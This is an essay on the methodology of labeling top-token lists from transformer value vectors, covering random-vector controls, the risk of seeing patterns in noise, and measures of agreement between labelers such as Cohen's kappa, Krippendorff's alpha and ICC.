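The better rule depends on what a paper claims. If it gives each vector a single name, most of the list should fit that name. If it claims only that the vectors contain some recognizable structure, a strict rule can miss that structure. Avrahamy and colleagues note that most neurons and attention heads encode several concepts at once. A neuron that promotes both legal terms and fish would fail Millidge and Black's rule even though two labels describe it well.

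### Underestimate or overestimate

Geva and colleagues argue that their coverage figures underestimate how often concepts occur, because annotators see tokens without context and many tokens are rare words, fragments or words with several meanings. They add that some patterns take specialist knowledge to recognize, such as villages in Europe near rivers, or negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that mostly appear in negative sentences and questions. Annotators will miss some of these patterns, as the student missed *hind*.

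But annotators can also find patterns that aren't there. The students had to look for patterns, with a low threshold and no limit on how broad a pattern could be. An annotator with specialist knowledge, such as which European villages are near rivers, will recognize more real concepts but will also see more accidental groupings, because they know more categories that four unrelated names might fit.

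A simple model shows how large each error would have to be. Let t be the share of tokens that really belong to a concept, m the share of those tokens that annotators miss, and f the share of unrelated tokens that they assign to a concept anyway. The measured coverage is then

c = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

This is an underestimate only if the missed tokens, tm, outnumber the false ones, (1 − t)f. The coverage of lists from random vectors, 16% in GPT-2 and 22.7% in WikiLM, is a rough guide to f. With these values, GPT-2's 36.7% is an underestimate only if the students missed more than about 28% of the related tokens. For WikiLM, the threshold is about 18%.

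Miss rates that high are possible, especially in GPT-2, whose vocabulary includes word fragments, but the study didn't measure how many related tokens the students missed. The value of f is also uncertain. Once a reader has settled on a theme, borderline words may seem to fit it, which would make f higher in real lists than in random ones. But a real list with a strong theme has fewer tokens left over to form accidental groups.

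On balance, the errors in the one complete annotation make the count too high. Adding *hind* and removing the three naming words would give 25 tokens, or 83%, instead of 90%. We can't generalize from one list to all 280, but the paper's evidence doesn't establish that its figures are too low.

### Numerical scores

A researcher can also judge a list with a formula before reading any of its tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues propose kurtosis, which measures how far a set of scores is dominated by a few extreme values. For a vector whose token scores z_w have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average over the vocabulary of

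((z_w − μ) / σ)^4

They tested the measure on neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B the figure was 95%.

That is a clear difference, but not enough to identify concept neurons reliably. If 1% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B's layers were concept neurons and a researcher set the cutoff at their median kurtosis, it would keep half of them, or 0.5% of all neurons, along with about 10% of the rest. Only about one in twenty of the selected neurons would then be a concept neuron. Some of the others might encode concepts that nobody has identified, but high kurtosis shows only that a few tokens have extreme scores, and those tokens could be unrelated.

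Miyashita uses a different score, the average cosine similarity between each pair of the top twenty tokens' rows in the output embedding matrix. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

This comes closer to measuring whether the tokens belong together, but they can belong together for reasons other than meaning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of the highest-scoring lists consist of Korean characters, which Miyashita describes as sharing a script but not a meaning. In GPT-OSS-120B, the highest-scoring list consists of punctuation and common words such as *and*, *the* and *to*, the kind of list the stopword exclusion would remove. Miyashita therefore inspects the tokens to decide what kind of similarity a high score reflects, and gives no rule for how many tokens must fit the resulting name.

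### What to decide before reading the lists

The labeler should decide in advance whether to report a share of tokens or a share of vectors, how many tokens must fit a concept, and whether a list may have more than one. The labeler should also decide whether stopwords, punctuation, names, capital letters and shared scripts count.

The labeler also needs a rule for variants of the same word, because four spellings of "thank" would meet a four-token threshold on their own. In the WikiLM list, merging words that differ only in capitals or endings, such as *lead* and *leading* or *north* and *northbound*, reduces the 24 position words to 20. The labeler should also decide whether to count any sense of a word or only the most common one, which affects words like *hind* and *posterior*.

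The breadth of a label is harder to fix in advance, because nobody knows which labels will come up. One check is to draw a hundred random tokens from the vocabulary and count how many fit a proposed label. If ten do, four matches in a list of thirty are unremarkable. The labeler can decide beforehand how many of the random tokens may fit a label and apply that limit to every label.

The rule should also cover lists with no clear answer. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to give each cluster found inside another model a name of two to six words. In a separate step, the labeling model classifies each English concept as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. The researchers treat the names as hypotheses and keep them out of the measures used to find the clusters, but their summaries of concept types do depend on the labeling model's output.

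No rule will cover every list, so it helps to test the rule on a few dozen lists outside the sample and revise it before labeling the sample. Recording a decision for each token, as Geva and colleagues' students did, takes longer than recording a yes or no for the whole list. But someone who prefers a threshold of ten tokens, or wants to leave out stopwords, can then recalculate the result without relabeling the lists.

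## How often chance alone produces a nameable list

A list with no real theme can still satisfy a labeling rule. Millidge and Black give this list as an example of words with no shared meaning: *mathemat, Iran, sophistic, methamphetamine, pty, trivia, sushi, disag, byter, etry, USB, homebrew, Mahjong, onel, Figure*. A reader looking for themes could group *trivia, sushi, homebrew* and *Mahjong* under "evenings with friends", and *mathemat, byter, USB* and *Figure* under "computing and mathematics". If a concept needs at least four tokens, both groups qualify, and together they cover 53% of the list. The average coverage for the value vectors that Geva and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 was lower, at 36.7%.

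Coverage figures therefore need a baseline, the coverage that the same reader would report for meaningless lists. This baseline depends on both how readily people see patterns and how often tokens form groups by chance.

### How readily people see patterns

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced the term apophenia (*Apophänie*) in a 1958 book on the early stages of schizophrenia. Psychologists now also use it for healthy people's ordinary habit of seeing patterns in randomness. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* explains that Conrad described a phase of mounting tension, like an actor's before going on stage, which may end when a delusional meaning arrives as a revelation and brings relief. A theme that suddenly makes sense of thirty puzzling tokens can also feel like a discovery, whether or not it is real.

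The task closest to reading a token list is judging whether three words belong together. In *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used triads such as *deep, salt, foam*, which all relate to the sea, and *dream, ball, book*, which have no common associate. Participants saw each triad for 1.5 seconds and then had two seconds to answer. Excluding related triads for which they could name the linking word, the 35 healthy participants called 47% of the related triads and 28% of the unrelated ones coherent. For the 35 patients with depression, the figures were 50% and 32%. Both groups were more likely to call a triad coherent if its words were positive, although positive words are no more likely to be related.

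These were snap judgments, whereas Geva and colleagues' annotators spent several minutes on each list. The extra time lets a labeler check a hunch, but it also lets them make more attempts to find a theme.

Instructions affect the result too. In *Connecting the dots* (2017), van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio asked 223 people to guess the next toss after random sequences of ten coin tosses. They told one group to look for a pattern in each sequence, and told the other that the sequences were random and each toss independent. Both groups then rated the same sequences from 1 (totally random) to 7 (totally showing a pattern). The group told to look for patterns averaged 4.03, and the other group 3.32. The reminder about randomness may explain as much of the gap as the search for patterns does. Still, the instructions in the 2022 annotation study, which include "the goal is to identify repetitive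 patterns", resemble those for the first group.

Expectations have a similar effect. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) had 723 people look for a face or a house in noisy images, some of them pure noise. When half of the images contained a target, participants reported one in 22% of the pure-noise images. The rate was 15% among people who had learned that a quarter would contain a target, and 26% among those who expected three quarters.

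False alarms were also more common for houses (25%) than for faces (17%). Müller and Hartmann suggest that the house pictures varied more, and that varied material may lead to more creative answers. Token concepts vary far more than houses do. The researchers also removed two noise images that participants had often misjudged, because on inspection the images seemed to contain facial features. Token lists contain such accidental resemblances too. A reader may correctly notice four leisure words in a meaningless list and be wrong only in assuming that they appear together for a reason.

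People also tend to see the same things in noise. *Creative, yet not unique?* associates apophenia with common meanings, such as faces and human figures, not with unique ones. Two readers could therefore find the same accidental theme in a list.

A token list leaves more room for apophenia than these experiments did. Tokens such as *Figure* and *disag* appear without a surrounding sentence to settle their meaning. Müller and Hartmann's participants also knew they were looking for a face or a house, whereas a labeler can use any category and can choose it after seeing the tokens.

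### Thirty independent draws

If the thirty tokens in a list are independent random draws, a category that covers 1% of the vocabulary almost never reaches the four-token threshold. A category that covers 5%, or about 2,500 of GPT-2's tokens, reaches it about 6.1% of the time.

A reader who knows twenty such categories has many more chances. If the categories succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability that at least one qualifies is

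1 − (1 − 0.0608)^20 ≈ 0.71

This reader would find an average of 1.2 concepts in each meaningless list, slightly more than the 1.1 that the students found in GPT-2's real value vectors.

Twenty is only an illustrative number, since nobody knows how many categories a labeler can draw on. The categories also wouldn't be independent. If they divided the whole vocabulary without overlapping, the 71% would rise to about 79%, because a token outside one category has to be in another. If they overlapped heavily, as "plurals" and "nouns" do, the figure would fall. Labelers also won't notice every match.

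But concepts that arise by chance are small. When a 5% category reaches the threshold in independent draws, it averages 4.3 tokens, while the concepts in the real lists averaged 10 or 11. The size of a concept is therefore better evidence against chance than the number of concepts.

Millidge and Black's stricter rule, which requires 70–80% of the tokens to fit one theme, is much harder to meet by chance. Even if a category covered a third of the vocabulary, only about one in 23,000 lists of thirty independently drawn tokens would have at least 21 that fit it. Chance would therefore be a negligible problem for strict rules if the tokens really were independent.

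### Why related tokens arrive together

Because related tokens such as *dog* and *dogs* tend to have similar rows in the output embedding matrix, even a random vector tends to give them similar scores. This effect has an exact size. Let v be a vector whose coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The scores of tokens u and w then vary together across random vectors, with covariance

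Cov(e_u · v, e_w · v) = σ² (e_u · e_w)

Dividing by the two standard deviations, σ|e_u| and σ|e_w|, shows that the correlation between the scores equals the cosine similarity of the two rows.

A top-thirty list holds 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary. If all rows have the same length, a token needs a score about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to get in. Once one token is on the list, a second token with an unrelated row still has a 0.06% chance, but the chance is about 4% if the two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and about 14% at 0.7. If the first token has 25 neighbors at a similarity of 0.7, three or four of them would also be on the list on average, which is enough for a concept under the four-token rule. The tokens would be related, but the theme would come from the vocabulary, since the vector was random.

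Tokens with longer rows also have scores that vary more. A token whose row is 20% longer than the others' needs to score only 2.7 standard deviations above its own mean to reach a random top thirty, which makes it nearly six times as likely to appear there. If a whole class of tokens has long rows, random lists will contain too many of them, and readers may notice what those tokens have in common.

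Word frequency can produce another accidental theme. Millidge and Black found that the two ends of an attention head's first singular vector almost always list the most and the least frequent tokens. Geva and colleagues found a group of value vectors in the upper layers that promote unlikely tokens, such as rare ones. These findings suggest that frequency is a prominent direction in the space, so a vector that points partly along it for any reason will have common words or rare tokens at the top of its list. A reader can easily label the common words "function words", and may find a label for the rare tokens too.

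### Labeling lists from random vectors

A random-vector control measures these effects together. Labelers receive top-token lists from random vectors and apply the usual rule. Geva and colleagues sampled ten random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the real value vectors.

| | WikiLM, real | WikiLM, random | GPT-2, real | GPT-2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
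| Share of tokens with a concept | 55.1% | 22.7% | 37% | 16% |
| Concepts per vector | 1.5 | about 0.5 | 1.1 | about 0.5 |

Random lists therefore reached more than 40% of the coverage of real ones, but the kind of concept differed sharply. WikiLM's random lists yielded only names. In GPT-2, the students assigned 4% of the tokens in random lists to semantic concepts, compared with 24.9% in real lists.

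This difference is the best evidence in the study that value vectors carry meaning. In GPT-2, the real lists' advantage comes entirely from semantic concepts. Subtracting the semantic tokens from the totals leaves tokens with syntactic labels, such as plurals or verb forms, which account for about 12% in both the real and the random lists. Some syntactic labels may still be correct, but their overall frequency is not evidence that GPT-2's value vectors encode syntax.

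Tokens in the random lists also come in groups. WikiLM's ten lists had about five concepts, all names, each covering about 14 tokens. If names made up 22.7% of the draws and the draws were independent, 93% of the lists would have contained at least four names. But at most about half the lists had a concept, so the names must have been concentrated in some lists and scarce in others. Similar embeddings would produce this pattern.

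The control has only ten vectors, so it gives an imprecise estimate. Five concepts in ten lists are compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.2 to 1.2 concepts per list. That range includes the 1.1 for GPT-2's real vectors but not the 1.5 for WikiLM's. The results for semantic concepts in GPT-2 are more convincing, because 4% of 300 tokens is only 12, enough for at most three concepts of four tokens each.

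Geva and colleagues do not say whether the students knew which lists were random. If the students knew, they may have searched those lists less hard. Müller and Hartmann's participants had about 1.7 times as many false alarms when they expected many targets as when they expected few. If knowing lowered the students' coverage of random lists by the same factor, blind labeling would have raised it to about 28% for GPT-2 and 39% for WikiLM. This is a rough guess from a very different task, but it suggests that coverage would still be higher for the real lists, though by a much smaller margin.

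An appendix to the same study compares the top thirty tokens of real and random vectors and finds an overlap of about 0%. So vectors don't all produce the same list, as they would if a few tokens with long rows always came first. The low overlap doesn't show that the real lists are more meaningful, because the lists of two random vectors would also overlap very little.

Millidge and Black ran a similar control for singular vectors. They decomposed random Gaussian matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary and saw no semantic structure. The singular vectors of such a matrix point in random directions, so this result fits the low semantic rate in Geva and colleagues' random lists. It also supports Millidge and Black's claim that their cleanest lists are very unlikely to be accidents. But they don't report how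 many random lists they read or any attempt to hide which lists were random, so their control doesn't provide a chance rate to compare with their reported rate of 70–80%.

### The dead salmon

A labeler who tries many categories on each list of top tokens risks finding one that fits by chance. The neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated the same risk in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon where the signal appeared to respond to the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

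*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon as a system that is known to contain no relevant mechanism but for which a full analysis still returns an explanation. The paper collects cases from much of the field. In one, sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into separate features, found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests removes the simplest false findings. The harder cases are results that look strong compared with pure chance but not compared with a randomized network.

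The researchers demonstrate this with probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from another model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But when the researchers trained probes on 100 copies of BERT, each with new random weights, the probes on the original model did not do significantly better at any layer.

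Another of their experiments is closer to vocabulary projection because it kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the blocks. It tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from their names in the small model Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random blocks reduced this only to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training added something, but much of the geography was already in the embeddings. Similarly, much of the coherence in a list of European cities may come from the embedding matrix, and little from the neuron that supposedly encodes "European cities".

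The researchers also warn against reading too much into a failed comparison. In a part-of-speech test, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized models, but they note that the other layers still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it comes from the token embeddings. Similar caution applies to the syntactic concepts in GPT-2, since a real vector may promote plurals even if random vectors often do too.

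Their framework exempts exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses. Researchers don't need a random control when they read token lists to decide which neuron to study next, but they do need one when they report that a certain percentage of neurons are interpretable.

### Stronger controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several randomized comparisons, including random rotations of a model's internal vectors and new random weights in selected blocks. These two are nearly the same test when weights are projected onto the vocabulary, because a token ranking depends only on a vector's direction and both methods usually produce random directions. The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix also have random directions, so a researcher who ran all three and found few themes would have essentially repeated one control three times. The following comparisons differ more from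 one another.

| Vectors to project | Embedding matrix | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| From an untrained model | Untrained | How many themes readers find when the embeddings carry no meaning |
| Random directions | Trained | How many themes the vocabulary supplies without help from the vectors |
| Real vectors with the values of each coordinate shuffled among neurons | Trained | Whether extreme values in single coordinates are enough to produce themes |
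| Random draws with the mean and covariance of a layer's vectors | Trained | Whether themes belong to the layer as a whole or to particular neurons |
| From a partly trained model | Partly trained | When in training the themes appear |

An untrained model is too weak a baseline on its own. Its embeddings for *dog* and *dogs* are no more alike than its embeddings for *dog* and *steel*, so its lists are close to independent draws from the vocabulary. A trained model could produce more nameable lists than this baseline simply because training has given related tokens similar embeddings. The baseline is more useful when compared with the random-direction control, because the difference between them estimates how much the embeddings contribute.

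Matching the covariance takes a little more work. The researcher computes the mean μ of a layer's value vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The next step is to find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ. A random vector is then

v = μ + Lz

where z consists of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. These vectors vary along the same directions as the real ones. If the layer's vectors differ from one another mainly in how much they favor rare tokens, for example, so will the random ones. A random vector with only the right mean and standard deviation misses such patterns.

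A layer's covariance can also contain what the model has learned. If two hundred neurons write in a "food" direction, the random vectors will point toward food more often too. So even if these lists contain as many themes as real ones, the themes could still reflect what the model learned. But the result would show that equally good lists can be produced without knowing anything about individual neurons, which is a problem for a paper that names neurons one by one.

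Whichever vectors a researcher chooses, labelers should be blind to which lists are real and which are random. The lists should have the same format, carry no layer or neuron numbers and come in random order. The researcher should also report what the labelers were told about the share of random lists, because Müller and Hartmann's participants saw more faces and houses when they expected more. Asking the labelers to guess which lists are real helps test the blinding, which has failed if they can tell from superficial signs such as more word fragments. At 8.5 minutes per list, labeling 120 random lists in addition to the 120 from GPT-2 would have taken another 17 hours.

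The number of random lists also limits what a study can say about one component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general formula for the probability of doing at least as well by chance. For a real list with a given coverage and B random lists, it becomes

p = (1 + number of random lists with at least the same coverage) / (B + 1)

With ten random lists, p can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so even a perfect list couldn't pass the usual 5% threshold. Twenty random lists are just enough, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Someone who searches all 36,864 of GPT-2's value vectors and divides the threshold by the number of tests would need about 737,000 random lists. Scoring that many is practical only with a score that a computer can calculate, such as kurtosis or the average similarity of the tokens' embeddings.

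## Measuring whether labelers agree

A random-vector control shows how many themes one group of labelers finds by chance, but another group might find different themes in the same lists. The WikiLM list of position words is a small example. The student's annotation, the "ahead and behind" reading and the four-theme reading all include at least one concept, but their concepts cover 27, 19 and 30 of the thirty words, respectively, and have different names.

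Labelers can disagree about whether a list has a concept, which tokens fit that concept, and what to call it. They answer the first question with a yes or no, the second by marking tokens, and the third with a phrase. Labelers may agree on one question but not on another, so agreement on each needs to be measured separately.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two labelers, A and B, read the same 100 lists and record whether each one has a concept.

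| | B: concept | B: no concept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: concept | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| A: no concept | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Labelers A and B give the same answer for 45 + 20 = 65 lists, so their raw agreement is 65%. Much of that agreement would be expected even if their answers were unrelated. A says "concept" for 65% of the lists and B for 60%, so by chance both would say "concept" for 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of them and "no concept" for 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%, which gives an expected agreement of 53%.

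Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the labelers actually fill. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which applies a variant of kappa to labels for web documents, gives the standard formula, where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the expected agreement:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.65 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

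Similar rates of interpretable lists don't show that labelers see concepts in the same lists. A found 65% of the lists interpretable and B found 60%, but of the 80 lists in which at least one of them saw a concept, both saw one in only 45. If A and B published their rates in separate papers, readers would probably take the second paper as a replication of the first.

An estimate from 100 lists is also imprecise. The standard error of kappa is roughly

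√(P_o(1 − P_o) / n) / (1 − P_e) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) / 0.47 ≈ 0.10

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.45. Halving its width would take 400 lists. At the 8.5 minutes per list that the 2022 annotation study needed, that is about 57 hours of work for each labeler.

### When almost every list passes

Kappa can be close to zero even when labelers rarely disagree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two domain experts gave the same judgment on 92.1% of 542 items, but their kappa was −0.014. They judged nearly all the items to be correct, so they would have agreed about as often by chance.

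The same thing happens with the WikiLM list if we ask which of its words belong to any concept. The student and the four-theme reading agree on 27 of the 30 words, or 90%. But the four-theme reading includes every word, so agreement would be 90% whichever 27 words the student had picked, and kappa is 0. The student and the "ahead and behind" reading agree on only 20 words, or 67%, but their kappa is higher, at about 0.15.

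A lenient labeling rule makes this problem more likely. In their 2020 study of keys, Geva and colleagues report that the experts found at least one pattern for every key. If a second set of experts had done the same, raw and expected agreement on whether a key has a pattern would both have been 100%, and the formula would have divided zero by zero.

One remedy is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for yes-or-no answers is 2P_o − 1. It is 0.84 for the two experts and 0.30 for A and B. However, it fixes the expected agreement at 50% regardless of how often the labelers say yes, so two people who accept everything can get a high score. Reporting the full two-by-two table is safer, because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

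### Other statistics

Cohen's kappa compares two labelers who choose between categories. Other designs call for other statistics.

| What the labelers record | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Categories, two labelers | Cohen's kappa |
| Categories, three or more labelers | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered grades, such as 0, 1 or 2 | Weighted kappa |
| Any of these, with missing answers | Krippendorff's alpha |
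| Scores on a numerical scale | Intraclass correlation (ICC) |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so on a three-point scale, a 0 against a 2 counts more than a 1 against a 2. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two annotators graded machine-written explanations on such scales. Their weighted kappa was 0.8 for the quality of a description, but only 0.46 for whether a proposed experiment fully tested the hypothesis. The researchers resolved disagreements by keeping the lower score, which makes the evaluation stricter but doesn't establish which annotator was right.

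Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. Alpha works with any number of labelers, even if some of them don't rate every item. For A and B, alpha is also about 0.26.

Alpha is a suitable measure of whether labelers agree on which tokens belong to a concept. The closest available measurements come from studies of which words in a text justify its classification. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 for words that show whether a film review is positive, 0.64 for words that bear on whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.46 for words that mark a text as hateful. Labelers may therefore agree well on which tokens belong to "food" and much less on which belong to "authority". The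 two higher figures are probably inflated, because those annotators checked words that a language model had already picked out.

The ICC is for scores, such as a rating of coherence from 1 to 5. Its simplest form, ICC(1), is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between lists:

ICC(1) = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between lists, and σ_w² is the variance among ratings of the same list. This form suits studies in which different people rate different lists, so a labeler who rates every list generously adds to the measured disagreement.

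Researchers often describe these numbers in words, but not consistently. *Learning to Explain* calls an alpha of 0.64 "moderate", while a study of BERT calls a kappa of 0.64 "substantial". Choosing a numerical target in advance is more useful. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven language models rated the methods and claims of papers on an ordered scale, and the researchers set a target alpha of above 0.6 before seeing the data.

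### Comparing names

Free-text labels are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. Two labelers may describe the same tokens in different words, such as "food and drink" and "things on a café menu". They may also both write "names" when one means surnames and the other includes towns. And because labelers don't choose from a fixed set of labels, there is no obvious way to calculate how often they would agree by chance.

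One solution is to have labelers choose from a fixed set of categories. If a list can have several concepts, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a match. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, each annotator could give a document up to two labels, and two annotators counted as agreeing if they shared any label. Giving two labels makes a chance match more likely, so the expected agreement accounts for how many labels each annotator tends to give. The same correction would make sense for token lists when some labelers name more themes than others.

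Researchers can also compare names by what they cover, ignoring their wording. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people named visual concepts in the activations of a neural network. The annotators agreed strongly on which activations deserved a name. The researchers then compared the concepts by looking at which activations each annotator had placed under them. Two concepts could correspond one to one, one could contain the other, or they could be incompatible. Applied to the WikiLM list, this method would show that the student's "positions/directions" contains nearly everything in "ahead and behind", so the two labels differ mainly in breadth.

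The word intrusion test doesn't use names. Researchers developed it for topic models, which are programs that group words by the documents they appear in. The labeler sees, for example, five words from one group and an intruder from another, in random order, and tries to spot the intruder. A guess is right one time in six. If at least five out of ten labelers find the intruder, luck is an unlikely explanation, because ten people guessing would do that well only about 1.5% of the time.

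For a value vector, the five words would come from its top-token list, and the intruder would be a token that scores low for this vector but high for another, so that labelers couldn't spot it just because it was rare. The intruder should also match the other tokens in capitalization and length. Unlike free naming, the test has a built-in chance rate. But labelers might also find the intruder in lists from random vectors, so the test still needs a random-vector control.

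### The missing figure for value vectors

Geva and colleagues report no measure of agreement between labelers in their 2022 study. They also don't say how many students labeled each value vector, so readers can't tell whether any two students labeled the same one. They describe the task as "hard for humans", which is a reason to expect disagreement.

In the 2020 study, one expert annotated each key, so agreement between labelers could not be measured. Geva and colleagues use the term "agreement rate" for how often a value vector's top token matches the word that follows the text that most strongly activates its key, not for agreement between labelers. This rate is close to zero in the lower layers and rises to about 3.5% in the upper ones.

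*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* includes a later human evaluation of feed-forward neurons, but it also doesn't measure agreement between labelers, since one author did all the judging. That author judged 200 features of the model Gemma-2-2B, 50 of them ordinary feed-forward neurons, without knowing which method had produced each one. The author read the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly, not its top tokens, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 neurons.

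This result is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, in which experts found a pattern for every key. In both studies, people looked for patterns in the texts that activate a neuron, but the failure rate was 0% in the 2020 study and 72% in this one. The studies used different models, numbers of texts and labeling rules, any of which could explain much of the gap. Differences between the labelers could also explain much of it, but neither study had two people judge the same neuron, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

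There seems to be no published measure of how well labelers agree on concept labels for value vectors. Labelers may well disagree often, but the evidence for this is indirect, such as the different ways of reading a single token list and results from similar tasks.

### The Guide Labs study

The most informative of these similar tasks comes from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 33,732 concepts that the company built to annotate training data. A language model named each concept, and the researchers wanted to know whether people would recognize the concepts and accept the names.

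The annotators worked from lists of words, but these came from text statistics, not vocabulary projection. For each concept c, the researchers ranked words by their lift, which is how much more common a word is in passages about the concept than in passages generally:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word with a frequency of 5% in passages about immunology and 0.1% overall would have a lift of 50. The researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed very rare ones, so their lists had fewer fragments and near-duplicates than a typical top-token list. That probably made the lists easier to label.

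In the first phase, nine annotators gave 303 responses to the lists for 100 concepts, with a median of three annotators per concept. They saw only the words, wrote a name for each list, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognizable concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5, 27% at 3, and 17% at 1 or 2, which the researchers class as incoherent or noisy. These rates don't describe the whole library, because the sample took ten concepts from each of nine subject areas and ten from the rest, while science alone accounts for 38% of the library's concepts.

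The ICC(1) was 0.43, so less than half of the variance in the ratings came from differences between the lists. One person's rating is therefore a poor guide to a list's coherence, but averaging several ratings helps. The reliability of an average of k ratings is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

which gives about 0.69 for three annotators. It would take six to get above 0.8.

For 53% of the concepts, the annotators were unanimous on whether the words were coherent. That is about twice the rate expected by luck if every concept had exactly three annotators, each with a 55% chance of answering "coherent" (0.55³ + 0.45³ ≈ 26%). Under the same assumptions, any two annotators agreed about 69% of the time, giving a kappa of about 0.37. This is higher than the kappa for A and B in the worked example, but far too low to treat annotators as interchangeable.

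In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well candidate names fitted the word lists for 34 of the 100 concepts. They didn't know where any name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The candidates included distractors, which were the names of related concepts.

| Candidate name | Mean fit (1–5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Machine label | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human label from the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
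| Distractor with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

This design avoids the problem of comparing free-text names, since two people can choose different words and still judge each other's names against the list. Human labels received a 4 or 5 in 63% of ratings. In the other 37%, the rater didn't clearly accept a name that another person had written for the same list.

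Human labels averaged 3.50, but distractors, which were names of different concepts with similar embeddings, still averaged 2.72. Some of a label's score therefore comes from being in roughly the right area, and the 3.50 would look better than it is without the distractors for comparison.

The machine labels did better than the human ones. They received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, and in direct comparisons a machine label beat a human label with a probability of 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). The machine labels led by 0.22 points on the least coherent lists and by more than 0.5 on the others. Madsen and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the language model was naming real structure, since a model that invented plausible names should have done about as well on incoherent lists as on coherent ones.

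However, the comparison wasn't quite even, because the model had named clusters of tags extracted from documents, while the annotators had only the word lists. The result shows that these machine labels describe the lists well, but not that a model would beat people when both see the same thirty tokens.

Madsen and colleagues also cite the study to support an automated score for concepts inside their own model, which relies on top tokens from vocabulary projection. The study's annotators never saw those lists. They were able to label words picked out by text statistics, which is encouraging for token lists, but agreement could easily be lower when the words include fragments such as *erning* and *reconc*.

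### Word clusters and embedding features

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the vectors that BERT's last layer produces for words in news sentences. Three annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 clusters and judged whether each was meaningful. They saw each cluster as a word cloud and could read the sentences its words came from. They also judged whether two neighboring clusters would form a meaningful group together.

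The final annotations classed 87.1% of the clusters as meaningful. The paper reports raw agreement of 91.7% and Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 on this question, and 82.1% and 0.64 on whether neighboring clusters belonged together. Kappa is slightly lower on the first question, despite the higher raw agreement, because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when annotators call nearly everything meaningful.

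These figures overstate how well the annotators agreed. According to an appendix, they compare each annotator's answers with the consolidated answer reached after disagreements were resolved, rather than with the other annotators' answers. Each annotator's own answers helped determine the consolidated one, which raises the measured agreement.

We can estimate how often two annotators agreed with each other. On average, each annotator differed from the consolidated answer on 8.3% of clusters. If all answers were yes or no and the consolidated answer always followed the majority, every disputed cluster had exactly one dissenter, so about 3 × 8.3% ≈ 25% of clusters were disputed. Two of the three pairs of annotators disagree on a disputed cluster, so a typical pair disagreed on about 17% of all clusters and agreed on 83%. With 87.1% of clusters meaningful, chance agreement is about 77.5%, and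 kappa falls to about 0.26. If the consolidated answer sometimes followed the minority, fewer clusters were disputed and kappa is higher.

The annotators didn't choose names independently either. Dalvi and colleagues collected the labels as the work went on and showed them to the annotators in later rounds, which saved time and kept the wording consistent. The final set has 174 labels. A shared list is useful for building a dataset, but we can't tell from it whether people would have thought of the same names on their own.

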